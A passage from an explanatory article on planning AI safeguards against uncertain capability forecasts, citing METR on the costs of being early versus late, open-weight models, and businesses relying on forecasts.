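| Trust the slow forecast and start in month 7 | Safeguards more than 10 months late | Safeguards on time |

Starting early means safeguards are ready at most seven months before anyone needs them, while starting late could leave a dangerous ability without safeguards for most of a year. So when the harm is severe, a forecast that is too steep is usually the less serious mistake for planning safeguards.

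Early work also has some value even if the danger comes later. METR argues that developers can use the extra time to test safeguards and reduce mistaken refusals, one of the main drawbacks of caution. Developers can prepare without switching on every restriction at once.

Being late matters less if a developer can correct the mistake. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten safeguards after a worrying trial, and METR considers a few months of higher risk tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Nobody can recall a model whose parameters are public, so its developer needs to prepare for abilities that people may draw out of it years later.

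Early preparation can still go wrong. Safeguards built for beginners may be useless if the real threat is teams of experts, whom the biology trial didn't study. Forecasters who repeatedly warn of dangers too early may also be ignored when one is close.

Which error is worse changes again when someone relies on a forecast. A company that stops training junior programmers because it expects AI to replace them within a year will be short of staff if the forecast predicted progress that was too fast. Waiting would make the company somewhat less efficient, but acting too early could leave it with work that neither people nor models can do.
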